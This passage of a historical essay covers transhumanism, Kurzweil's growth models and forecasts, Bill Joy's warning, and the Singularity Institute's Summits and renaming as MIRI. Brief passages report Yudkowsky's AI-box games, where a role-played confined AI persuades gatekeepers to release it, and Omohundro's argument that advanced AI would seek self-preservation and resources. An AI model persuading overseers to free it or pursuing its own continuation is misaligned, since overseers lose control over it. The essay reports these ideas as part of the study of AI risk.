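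The institute addressed that problem in one of the four programmes it set out in 2006, which concerned threats to the future of civilisation, and in a 2014 conference on existential risks. Its journal also published a long examination by Goertzel (2015) of *Superintelligence*, a book by the institute's co-founder Bostrom. Goertzel summarised Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI and perhaps a small set of government-approved researchers, and compared this position with the views of Yudkowsky and two researchers at the Global Brain Institute.

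Since 2016, however, the institute's work on AI has mostly concerned nearer-term problems. It and the University of Massachusetts Boston run a programme on AI and the future of work, democracy and conflict. Its researchers have asked whether regulators should treat AI therapy chatbots as medical devices, whether schools can prepare students for automation, and whether systems that predict people's wishes leave them with real choices. In 2025 UNESCO added the institute to its database of civil society organisations working on AI ethics and policy. The listing is a sign of the respectability the founders had wanted, but not evidence that UNESCO or any government followed the institute's advice.

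Hughes, himself a transhumanist, claimed only an indirect influence for the movement, telling Gizmodo that it had widened the range of acceptable opinion about human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, also an insider, made a stronger claim about its influence on AI. He described the transhumanist groups as "intellectual salons" where people found problems that they later worked on professionally, and gave Bostrom and Yudkowsky as examples.

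### Zoltan Istvan's elections

Zoltan Istvan, a former journalist for the National Geographic Channel and the author of the novel *The Transhumanist Wager*, founded the Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and ran for US president in 2016. He wanted to help scientists overcome ageing and death within 15 to 20 years. His 20-point platform also included a basic income and moving money from the military to science and medicine.

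AI was a smaller part of the campaign. Istvan called for safeguards against the abuse of new technology and promoted the idea of an AI president. Before the campaign, he had predicted that in less than 25 years "AI Day" would replace Christmas as the most important holiday. Voters who followed him would have heard that AI was going to change the world, but the FAQ had explained the danger of a machine with the wrong goals much more clearly.

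He was very good at getting attention. In 2015 he spent almost four months crossing the country in a 38-foot bus made to look like a coffin, and delivered a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the US Capitol. Journalists from the *New York Times*, *Der Spiegel*, *The Verge* and the *Telegraph* rode along for parts of the journey. The BBC called him "the strangest candidate running for President" in a headline, and the *New York Times* ran one about a campaign "against death itself". As with the extropian handshake, the oddity attracted reporters, who then made it the focus of their coverage.

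Istvan's name was not on the ballot in any state. Some states count write-in votes only for candidates who have registered as write-ins. Istvan was the only minor-party nominee among the seven who registered in Florida, according to Ballot Access News' *Seven Presidential Candidates File to have Write-ins Counted in Florida*. He later ran under the labels of larger parties.

| Election | Office | Party | Result |
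|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | President | Transhumanist | 95 handwritten votes |
| 2018 | Governor of California | Libertarian | 14,462 votes, 15th in the primary |
| 2020 | President | Republican | 0.07% of the primary vote for declared Republican candidates |
| 2026 | Governor of California | Democratic | Withdrew before the primary |

The Green Papers' *2016 General Election* lists 95 votes from two states, about one in every 1.4 million cast nationwide. The total excludes write-in votes for him where officials did not tally them, but even a hundred times as many votes would have been a tiny share.

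Such a low total is weak evidence of how many people had heard of Istvan. Joseph Maldonado, the zoo owner who calls himself Joe Exotic, received 962 votes in the same election, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). He won 872 of them in Colorado, the one state that printed his name on the ballot, and 90 elsewhere. Istvan's total rose about 150-fold in 2018, when his name appeared on the California ballot beside that of an established party. The two elections differed in too many ways for the increase to show whether support for transhumanism had grown.

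AI had a larger place in Istvan's last campaign, when he ran for governor of California as a Democrat. He entered the race in spring 2025, campaigning on basic income, AI and putting robots in people's homes, and withdrew in February 2026 because he was not competitive enough. The Transhumanist Party continues under another chairman, Gennady Stolyarov II, but has no seats in Congress or any state legislature.

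## Ray Kurzweil's books, films and forecasts

### A bestselling author

Ray Kurzweil was a well-known inventor before he wrote about the Singularity. He had developed a reading machine for the blind and a synthesiser that could imitate a grand piano, and he received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999. This record made him harder to dismiss than the extropians, whom the press had treated as a cult. In *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay for the website Edge, he explained that he began tracking technology trends because most inventions fail by reaching the market at the wrong time.

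Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended by predicting that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he asked what life would be like afterwards. The 2001 press article *Kurzweil's law* called the 1999 book a best-seller that had "recharged the long-languishing debate" about machine intelligence. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) was also a bestseller, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. A book can become a bestseller in one good week, so the label is a poor guide to how many people bought either book. A blogger at The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, found the 2005 book "rather long and repetitive" but thought it was probably the standard introduction to the Singularity.

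Kurzweil also ran a website, KurzweilAI.net, which carried news and debates about AI and whose staff helped research the 2005 book. Max More and Hans Moravec checked parts of the manuscript, so Kurzweil's readers got ideas that transhumanists had already debated. Two films followed, *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about his life, and *The Singularity Is Near*, a docudrama starring "Ramona", his computer-generated female alter ego. In February 2011 *Time*, which then had a US circulation of more than three million, ran a cover story about him titled "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". That was probably the largest single audience the idea had ever had, although the title referred to immortality rather than AI.

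His courses reached far fewer people. Kurzweil and X Prize founder Peter Diamandis set up Singularity University in California to teach entrepreneurs and executives about fast-moving technologies. It charged $15,000 to $25,000, according to *Kamp Kurzweil* (2010), a post on the web forum MetaFilter. Some of his lectures were small too, such as one to about 400 people described in a Fortune profile. *Singularity Schtick*, a sceptical article in Scientific American, named the investor Peter Thiel among his admirers and noted that Bill Gates had endorsed Kurzweil's books. Many scientists were unimpressed. In *I Robot*, the biologist P. Z. Myers dismissed Kurzweil's theories as "New Age spiritualism".

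Many journalists now use "Singularity" in Kurzweil's sense, a merger in which people expand their minds by connecting them to machines. Vinge had used the word to mean the arrival of minds greater than human. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) introduced the idea to radio listeners as a merger, and The New Republic wrongly credited Kurzweil with naming it. In November 2026 a Croatian newspaper gave the same definition in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) ("People will reach the singularity within 19 years"), an article translated from *Popular Mechanics*. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted Kurzweil beside the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in a package called "Welcome to the Singularity".

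### The growth model

Kurzweil derived his dates from what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of technology gives people better tools for making the next one. He set out the mathematics in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), a dialogue on his website. The model's two main quantities are *V*, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

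In the simplest version, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and people gain new knowledge at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*),

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start and *k* is a constant. This is ordinary exponential growth. If *k* is 0.35 per year, knowledge and computing power both double about every two years and never stop.

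This version leaves out Hanson's point that people make the easy improvements first. If new knowledge becomes harder to find, so that it accumulates at a rate proportional to the square root of *W* instead of *W*, it grows only with the square of time, which is far slower than an exponential in the long run. The model also treats computing power as the only input to research, although chip designers also need factories, experiments and colleagues.

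Kurzweil thought that growth had been faster than exponential. According to his data, computing power for a given sum doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by about 2000. To explain the acceleration he added spending on computers, which was itself growing exponentially. If spending grows as e^(*at*), where *a* is its growth rate, the equation becomes

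d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*at*)*W*, so *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*a*)(e^(*at*) − 1)].

This is a true double exponential, because the growth rate rises exponentially too.

In 2002 Kurzweil printed the solution as (*b*^(*ct*))^(*dt*) and called it a double exponential, but multiplying the exponents gives *b*^(*cdt*²), whose growth rate rises only linearly. His data are good enough to distinguish the two. If the rate was a third of a doubling per year in 1900 and one doubling per year in 2000, a linear rise would mean that computing power doubled every 18 months in 1950. A true double exponential would give 21 months, which is closer to the two years he reported. The curve he fitted to the data was a true double exponential, and he printed the correct solution in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book.

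The weakness of this version is that spending on computers can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If spending starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 20% a year while the economy grows by 3%, it reaches 100% of the economy after about 30 years. Kurzweil expected computing to speed up economic growth as well, but he did not include this effect in the equation.

Moravec told him that even his first assumption was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, a computer becomes eight times as powerful if an algorithm halves the work, a chip layout gets twice as much from the same parts, and a process fits in twice as many parts. Moravec suggested that *V* might therefore grow exponentially with *W*, which would make both infinite within a finite time. After discussion, they agreed that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes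 older knowledge obsolete.

But it takes much less than Moravec's assumption to reach infinity. Kurzweil noticed that if both the power of each computer and the spending on computers grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge:

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*², so *W* = *W*₀/(1 − *kW*₀*t*).

This becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kW*₀). If the first doubling of knowledge takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. The model leaves out physics, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. He kept the double exponential. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he told the writer Kevin Kelly that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of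 infinite density.

The three versions predict very different futures, although they look similar. Kurzweil could not choose between them by measuring *W*. He could only fit curves to the price of computing. More accepted the trend in computing but expected people and organisations to take longer to make use of it.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power much as Bostrom did, but he assumed only 200 calculations per second for each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶. His curve implied that $1,000 would buy this much around 2023. In 2005 he halved the estimate for the brain but kept the date, which was consistent because the curve more than doubles every year by then, so halving the estimate moves the date by less than a year. But in *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005), written for a general audience, he gave the date as 2020.

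| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Record up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases | 2010s | Did not happen |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2023 | It bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ in 2023 |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Did not happen |
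| A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | AI passed a five-minute version in 2025 |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Too early to check |

Kurzweil's own figures show that computing power equal to a human brain's is taking longer to become available for $1,000 than he forecast. He told Science Friday in 2024 that one dollar bought 135 billion calculations a second, so $1,000 bought about 150 times less than he had forecast, or about 90 times less after adjusting for inflation since 2002. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024), he wrote that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out, but the double exponential he had fitted implied about 220,000 times as much. Computing power per dollar had doubled roughly every 16 months, and at that pace $1,000 would not buy the computing power he estimated for a brain in 2002 until about 2033.

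Kurzweil told Science Friday that the trend was an "absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph. A straight line on such a graph shows ordinary exponential growth, since double exponential growth would curve upwards. The evidence he now cites therefore supports the simplest version of his model, not the double exponential version he used to calculate his forecast dates.

In the same interview he said that matching human abilities would take "about a trillion calculations per second". If he meant a total, that is 20,000 times less than his 2002 estimate, and about $7 worth of computing would have been enough in 2024. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still 20 times less than the 2002 estimate. Either way, he has greatly lowered his estimate of the computing power needed but kept the date of 2029.

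The delay mattered less for AI than one might expect, because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres and trained large models there instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine. Kurzweil had expected software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, region by region. He was too optimistic about brain science, but engineers produced capable AI without it.

In the Turing test, a judge talks by text to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona. The bet has stricter rules, including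 two-hour interviews, but Kurzweil's forecast looks much better than it did in 1999. He recalls a conference at Stanford where the average guess was that it would take a hundred years. But his date was not unusual among people interested in the Singularity, since Vinge had already predicted superhuman intelligence by 2030.

The Turing test has also lost much of its importance. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposed a replacement on the grounds that the traditional test cannot reliably detect AGI. Kurzweil also uses a higher standard. Marcus (2024) reported in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil still expects an AI by 2029 that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. Lifeboat Foundation's 2026 podcast summary, *The Singularity Countdown*, describes an even higher standard, which requires the AI to have expertise in thousands of fields and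 combine ideas from them. Kurzweil has therefore made his prediction harder to meet, which a forecaster trying to rescue a bad prediction would not normally do.

The 2045 date has a weaker basis. Kurzweil chose it as the year when people would create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The arithmetic works if $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for ten billion human brains, and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing. However, the appendix to the same book projects that computing will reach that price around 2049. He also had no particular reason to choose a billion. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, the date depends partly on a guess about how much computing it takes to disrupt society. A thousand times human intelligence would presumably be disruptive too, and would arrive years earlier.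 The CogSci Summaries page on Goertzel's 2007 response to the book includes the reasonable complaint that such predictions need confidence intervals.

### Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems wrote the most widely read early reply to Kurzweil, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," published in *Wired* in April 2000. He had met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. Joy largely believed Kurzweil. He accepted that computers would keep improving for another 30 years, and expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030.

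Joy thought this made disaster more likely. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but he expected that small groups could misuse genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics with little more than knowledge and a computer. The products might also copy themselves, so one accident or attack could keep spreading. He concluded that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, a policy he called relinquishment.

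Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, but replied in his 2005 book that relinquishing whole fields would deprive people of great benefits and drive the work underground, making it harder for responsible scientists to develop defences. He accepted narrower limits on particular dangerous uses, and told Congress that the country needed a "Manhattan" style project to respond quickly to engineered viruses. His argument against broad bans is strongest for technologies that a small laboratory can develop in secret. It applies less well to today's most capable AI models, because companies train them in large data centres that are hard to hide.

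Kurzweil told his general readers much less about the danger that concerned Good and Vinge, losing control of the machines themselves. When he explained the perils of technology in 2005, his main example was a terrorist's virus. The eighth chapter of his book included a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, but in his Edge essay he predicted that people who stayed biological would experience machine intelligence as their "transcendent servants". In his essay, Joy warned the public much more clearly that the same progress might end badly, although he worried as much about nanotechnology and biology as about AI.

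### Goertzel and Yudkowsky on prediction

At a Foresight Institute gathering in spring 2002, Kurzweil led an "Open Singularity Discussion" and Yudkowsky led a discussion about "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity", as Angelica (2002) reported in *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*. In a disagreement that followed in June, Goertzel wrote on a mailing list that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the Singularity. Goertzel was sure that Kurzweil did so partly to "nudge the Singularity in a better direction", one less affected by people's fear and incomprehension.

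Yudkowsky disagreed in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He thought Kurzweil wanted only to convince audiences that the Singularity would happen, and so preferred a model in which nobody's choices mattered. If individuals could make the Singularity come sooner or turn out better, it might also fail to happen or turn out badly without them, and Kurzweil would have to defend that possibility in front of an audience. Yudkowsky thought this also explained why Kurzweil insisted on reverse-engineering the brain, because it was easier to persuade people on television that scientists could copy a brain than that they could understand intelligence.

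In a public online chat, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), Yudkowsky asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 if the Singularity would not "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Kurzweil answered that one machine passing the Turing test would not change history at once, and that such machines would need more time to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also asked what they would tell the first team to build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil suggested "Respect your elders", while Vinge repeated his warning about arms races, which he thought were the most likely to end in "hellish disasters".

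Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was only "the ordinary progress of technology". This criticism fits Kurzweil's growth model well, because his equations use the same *k* before and after computers reach human level, even if much faster machines then do the research. Yudkowsky recalled asking him why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky found the answer bizarre, but Hanson's point about easy improvements makes it defensible, because researchers might need more and more help just to maintain the same pace. However, Kurzweil never showed that faster thinking would offset harder problems closely enough to keep the pace steady.

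The evidence on Kurzweil's attitude to action is mixed. When a programmer in the chat asked how to help, Kurzweil answered that the Singularity would emerge from thousands of small advances, and suggested no project. But four months earlier he had told More that he shared More's dislike of waiting passively for the Singularity, and that people needed to keep their "eye on the ethical ball". Yudkowsky's claim that Kurzweil met any talk of influence with "blank incomprehension" was therefore too strong, though he was right that Kurzweil gave his audience very little to do.

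Even so, Yudkowsky thought that Kurzweil was probably doing more good than harm, because some readers would search for "Singularity" online and find the Singularity Institute, though he considered this an accident. He said he would think better of Kurzweil if Kurzweil's next book urged students to enter relevant professions, or if Kurzweil paid for some research. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that the master of ceremonies at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit introduced Kurzweil as the reason everyone was there.

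## The Singularity Institute and its public summits

### From hastening superintelligence to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil gave his audience nothing to do. In January 2000, when he was 20, he posted his own proposal, *The Plan to Singularity*, to the extropians' mailing list and two others. He wanted to explain how people could reach the Singularity and called for a new institution to do the work. In July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. He soon declared much of the plan obsolete. He had expected to need a whole AI industry, but now thought a private team could write a "seed AI" that would improve itself.

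At first Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a mind more intelligent than people would also be morally better, so people could trust it to choose good goals. He gave up this belief between 2000 and 2003, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its goals, but it does not make the goals good. Bostrom's imaginary park-bench machine would get better at making park benches as it became smarter, but it would not become kinder. Building a superintelligence sooner is therefore dangerous, because it leaves researchers less time to work out how to give it good goals.

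The term "Friendly AI" came before the full change of mind. The institute's first stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and Yudkowsky released his long technical document *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, on the day EXTRO-5 opened. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". By 2013 the institute's stated purpose was mainly research, advice and raising awareness, and it would build a superintelligence itself only "as necessary".

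Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that nobody could keep a superintelligence locked up. He played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer "gatekeeper" into releasing him. Two gatekeepers released him in 2002 and a third did in 2005. The players kept their conversations private, so outsiders cannot judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. The games are weak evidence about superintelligence, but they made Vinge's argument easy to understand.

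The institute continued to support attempts to build AGI. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it backed his open-source AGI project, OpenCog. His talk at the institute's 2007 public conference was titled "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Yudkowsky spoke at the same conference on "The Challenge of Friendly AI", so the audience heard both urgency and caution from the institute's staff.

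### Why a small research group ran a conference

The institute was short of money and people. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rational thinking to attract talent. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2005. The following winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000. In 2006 Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference.

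Staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that their outreach was "evangelism", meant to get more people interested and prepare for a Friendly AI team. The institute then had four full-time employees, with combined salaries of about $226,000 a year. It could not compete with technology companies on pay, so it had to find donors and researchers who already cared about the problem.

The talks in this table come from the list on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page.

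| Year | Date and place | Admission | Some speakers from outside transhumanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford University | Free | Sebastian Thrun on driverless cars, Bill McKibben on "Being good enough" |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, San Francisco | Probably charged | Google's Peter Norvig, the roboticist Rodney Brooks |
| 2008 | 25 October, San Jose | Charged | Intel's Justin Rattner, the science writer John Horgan |
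| 2009 | 3–4 October, New York | $498 for the weekend | The philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | Charged | The biologist Dennis Bray on "What cells can do that robots can't" |
| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | Charged | The neuroscientist Christof Koch, the economist Tyler Cowen |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, San Francisco | Charged | The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell |

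Attendance figures are incomplete. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported more than 800 people at the 2009 Summit. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put the usual audience at about 1,000. That is more than six times the attendance at EXTRO-5. Recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people online, according to *SIAI* (2011), a review of the institute's tax filings by an unaffiliated reader who decided to donate.

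The institute and its sponsors paid the first Summit's cost of $110,000. Accounts conflict on whether the second, in 2007, charged admission. The reviewer wrote that admission was free until 2008, but also found that the institute first received income from events in 2007 and that all such income came from the Summit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) put ticket sales for 2007 at $50,000. If the commenter was right, ticket sales covered about half of that year's reported cost of $101,577.

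In the post, Yudkowsky defended the 2008 fee by saying that past Summits had been "media successes" but not "fundraising successes". Thiel and other donors promised to give two dollars for every dollar people spent on tickets that year. If all 800 people at the 2009 Summit had paid $498, tickets would have raised about $400,000. Yet the Summit did not make a surplus until 2010, so either many people paid less or the event had become much more expensive. In early 2011, staff told GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

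### Speakers, sceptics and subjects

The Summits got leading outsiders on stage, which EXTRO-5 had failed to do. Norvig had co-written the standard AI textbook, and Brooks was a professor at MIT. Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, had argued two months before his talk that the gap between humans and machines would close by 2050. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Modha (2007) repeated the institute's announcement of "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". A year later he was on stage himself, describing IBM's work on emulating brains.

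The share of outsiders among the speakers grew. In 2006, 4 of the 11 people who gave talks had no close tie to transhumanism or its allied groups: Thrun, McKibben, the novelist Cory Doctorow and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 2012, outsiders gave 8 of the 16 talks and interviews. These counts are rough because it isn't always clear who was an insider. The institute got more outsiders by inviting them to talk about other subjects. All four outsiders in 2006 spoke about AI or the Singularity, but only two of the eight did in 2012.

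The organisers gave sceptics a fair amount of time. Brooks called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", a view close to More's Surge. Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. In 2011 Cowen debated the institute's president, Michael Vassar, about Cowen's thesis that innovation had slowed because people had already made the easy gains. Hanson had made a similar argument against Vinge. Mitchell spoke in 2012 about "the barrier of meaning", the difficulty of getting programs to understand what they process.

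These critics mostly doubted that superintelligence was close or that it would arrive suddenly. McKibben, an environmental writer, doubted that people should want to become more than human. Judging by their titles, none of them directly attacked the institute's central claim, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous. The audience therefore heard much more argument about whether the Singularity would come than about whether Friendly AI was the right response.

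The 2012 programme shows that AI risk could be a small part of a summit. The table sorts the sessions by title and leaves out the opening remarks.

| Subject | Sessions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of advanced AI | Luke Muehlhauser on the Singularity's "promise and peril", and probably Vinge on "first movers" | 2 |
| AI and the Singularity more generally | Kurzweil, Mitchell, Norvig, Hanson on emulated minds, Stuart Armstrong on AI predictions, Jaan Tallinn on the Singularity and metaphysics | 6 |
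| Biology and medicine | Personal genomics, viruses, health data | 3 |
| Human thought and society | Temple Grandin on kinds of minds, Steven Pinker on violence, Kahneman, Julia Galef on rationality | 4 |
| Mixed | Young holders of Thiel's fellowships | 1 |

Half the sessions concerned AI or the Singularity, but only one or two were mainly about danger. Some of the others may have touched on it. Yudkowsky, who had spoken every year except 2008, is not on the list. In 2006, three of the eleven talks had dealt with danger: Bostrom's on existential risks, Yudkowsky's on the intelligence explosion, and More's on whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom", the question on which Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

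### What the press and the institute took from the Summits

The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first Summit a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Three years later, *Forbes* put the movement's name in a headline and called the speakers "tech soothsayers". The article defined the Singularity as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence, which is closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Yudkowsky's. The most prominent coverage was *Time*'s cover story on Kurzweil, published six months after the 2010 Summit with a headline about immortality.

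The Summits therefore got the institute into the newspapers but didn't convey its argument very well. As with the extropians and Istvan, reporters preferred the strangest and most hopeful parts. The institute still considered the coverage a success. In its 2011 plan, it quoted a critic, Jaron Lanier, who had written that such ideas had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley".

Thiel was its most important donor. Tax filings show that in 2007 he gave $125,000, while Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Thiel had begun giving before the first Summit, so the event cannot explain his initial interest, though it may have helped to sustain it. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credited Vassar with nearly doubling the budget between 2009 and 2011, when he was also building up the Summit.

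The newsletter also credited him with ties to Chalmers, Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark, all of whom spoke at Summits. The best example of a Summit's influence is Chalmers, who spoke in 2009 and in 2010 published a long paper on the Singularity that introduced many academic philosophers to the subject.

The institute also listed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro among speakers who went on to do relevant work. In 2008 he published the argument that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly every goal. But his talk at the 2007 Summit was about self-improving AI, so the event probably gave him an audience for an idea he already had.

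The Summits also included people who were working to build AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, both spoke at that year's Summit, Hassabis on "a new approach to AGI". Christopher Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared in 2012 as one of Thiel's fellows. The Summits thus reached people who later became very influential in AI, though their presence doesn't show that they learned about AI risk there.

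### Selling the Summit and the name

By 2011 two organisations in the Bay Area had "Singularity" in their names, and people confused them. In *The Singularity Wars*, a writer on the forum LessWrong recalled that Yudkowsky summed up Singularity University's activities as "technoyay". Graduates of its courses talked about having been "at Singularity" the week before, which suggested to the writer that the word had lost its meaning.

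Singularity University offered to buy the Summit in late 2011. The institute entered negotiations in mid-2012, and Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December. The institute agreed to change its name and to help produce the conference for a few more years. Most of the money went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers.

MIRI's executive director, Muehlhauser, told supporters in the *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had spent twelve years mainly on "movement-building", and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. It also moved its courses in rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

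On 30 January 2013, the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said the immediate reason was to avoid confusion with Singularity University. Researchers whom its staff consulted about possible names had also warned that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The new name could have belonged to a university department, and MIRI's staff considered its vagueness an advantage.

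Three months later MIRI (2013) explained why it would do less public outreach in general. It was no longer clear that more outreach would achieve much, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were also telling the public about AI risk and had more prestige than MIRI.

MIRI wanted to work on mathematics instead, partly because academics would take it more seriously. Researchers have to accept several disputed assumptions before they can assess an argument about AI risk, but any mathematician with the right background can understand a clearly stated problem and may enjoy it without caring about AI. When MIRI posted a draft result online, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. The money spent on the first Summit would have paid for 22 small mathematics workshops at about $5,000 each.

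That comparison makes the workshops look better than it should, because by 2010 the Summit paid for itself. Ending it saved staff time more than money. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the institute would have kept running the Summit if Singularity University had not bought it, so the sale was not a judgment that the event was harmful. There was no Summit in 2013, and by the end of that year Singularity University had not scheduled another.

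### Did the Summits help or hurt?

The best evidence against public events comes from Muehlhauser's review. When he saw someone help MIRI for the first time, such as by donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had first come across it. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. The second was the "Sequences", his essays on reasoning. According to the 2011 plan, LessWrong, the site where Yudkowsky published many of the essays, had more than 100,000 visitors a month, so the writing also reached far more people than the Summits.

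Muehlhauser attributed the difference to self-selection. Talks about superintelligence attracted people interested in future technology. Yudkowsky's fiction and essays attracted people who wanted to reason better, and they were more likely to follow the argument and act on it. In 2013 MIRI's staff gave talks to about 195 people at universities, companies and a meeting of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Muehlhauser knew of donations only from the effective altruist audience of about 50 people.

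Muehlhauser's method had weaknesses. He asked people about their first contact, which would miss a Summit's influence on anyone who read the fan fiction first and decided to donate after attending. He also asked in a year without a Summit. MIRI had paid Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote the story, which gave it a reason to believe the writing was worthwhile. Muehlhauser called his conclusions provisional. Still, if the Summits had convinced many people, he should have heard about them often, and he did not report them among the most common answers.

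The argument that the Summits lost the institute respect among researchers is weaker. Researchers disliked names that sounded partisan, and headlines about transhumanists and immortality can't have helped. But the third edition of the textbook by Stuart Russell and Norvig, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI. Norvig had spoken at the Summit two years earlier. His talk may have had nothing to do with the new passage, but the Summits clearly had not kept the subject out of the textbook.

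A simpler explanation for the institute's low academic standing is that it had published little. According to its January 2013 newsletter, it had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticised the institute in May 2012, mainly questioning its arguments and its ability to produce results. A former contractor had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, which an intern discovered in 2009. The loss exceeded the cost of the first Summit and would have worried a careful donor more than any conference programme.

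*Timeline of AI safety* dates the field's separation from transhumanism and its move into the mainstream from 2013. The new name fits this pattern but cannot explain much of it, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and several new research centres appeared soon afterwards. The Summits helped the institute most when they led an academic such as Chalmers to write about the subject. They were less successful as public education, because the organisers gave a growing share of the programme to other topics and most newspaper readers heard about Kurzweil's hopes instead of Yudkowsky's warning. MIRI returned to public campaigning ten years later, this time with the warning as its main message.

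## Max More's ten scenarios

In 2009, Max More described ten possible futures. He thought the debate at the Singularity Summits was too narrow because people mostly argued for or against the Singularity. He had learned scenario planning from business planning and had written about how to do it well, so it is fair to judge his scenarios by his own advice.

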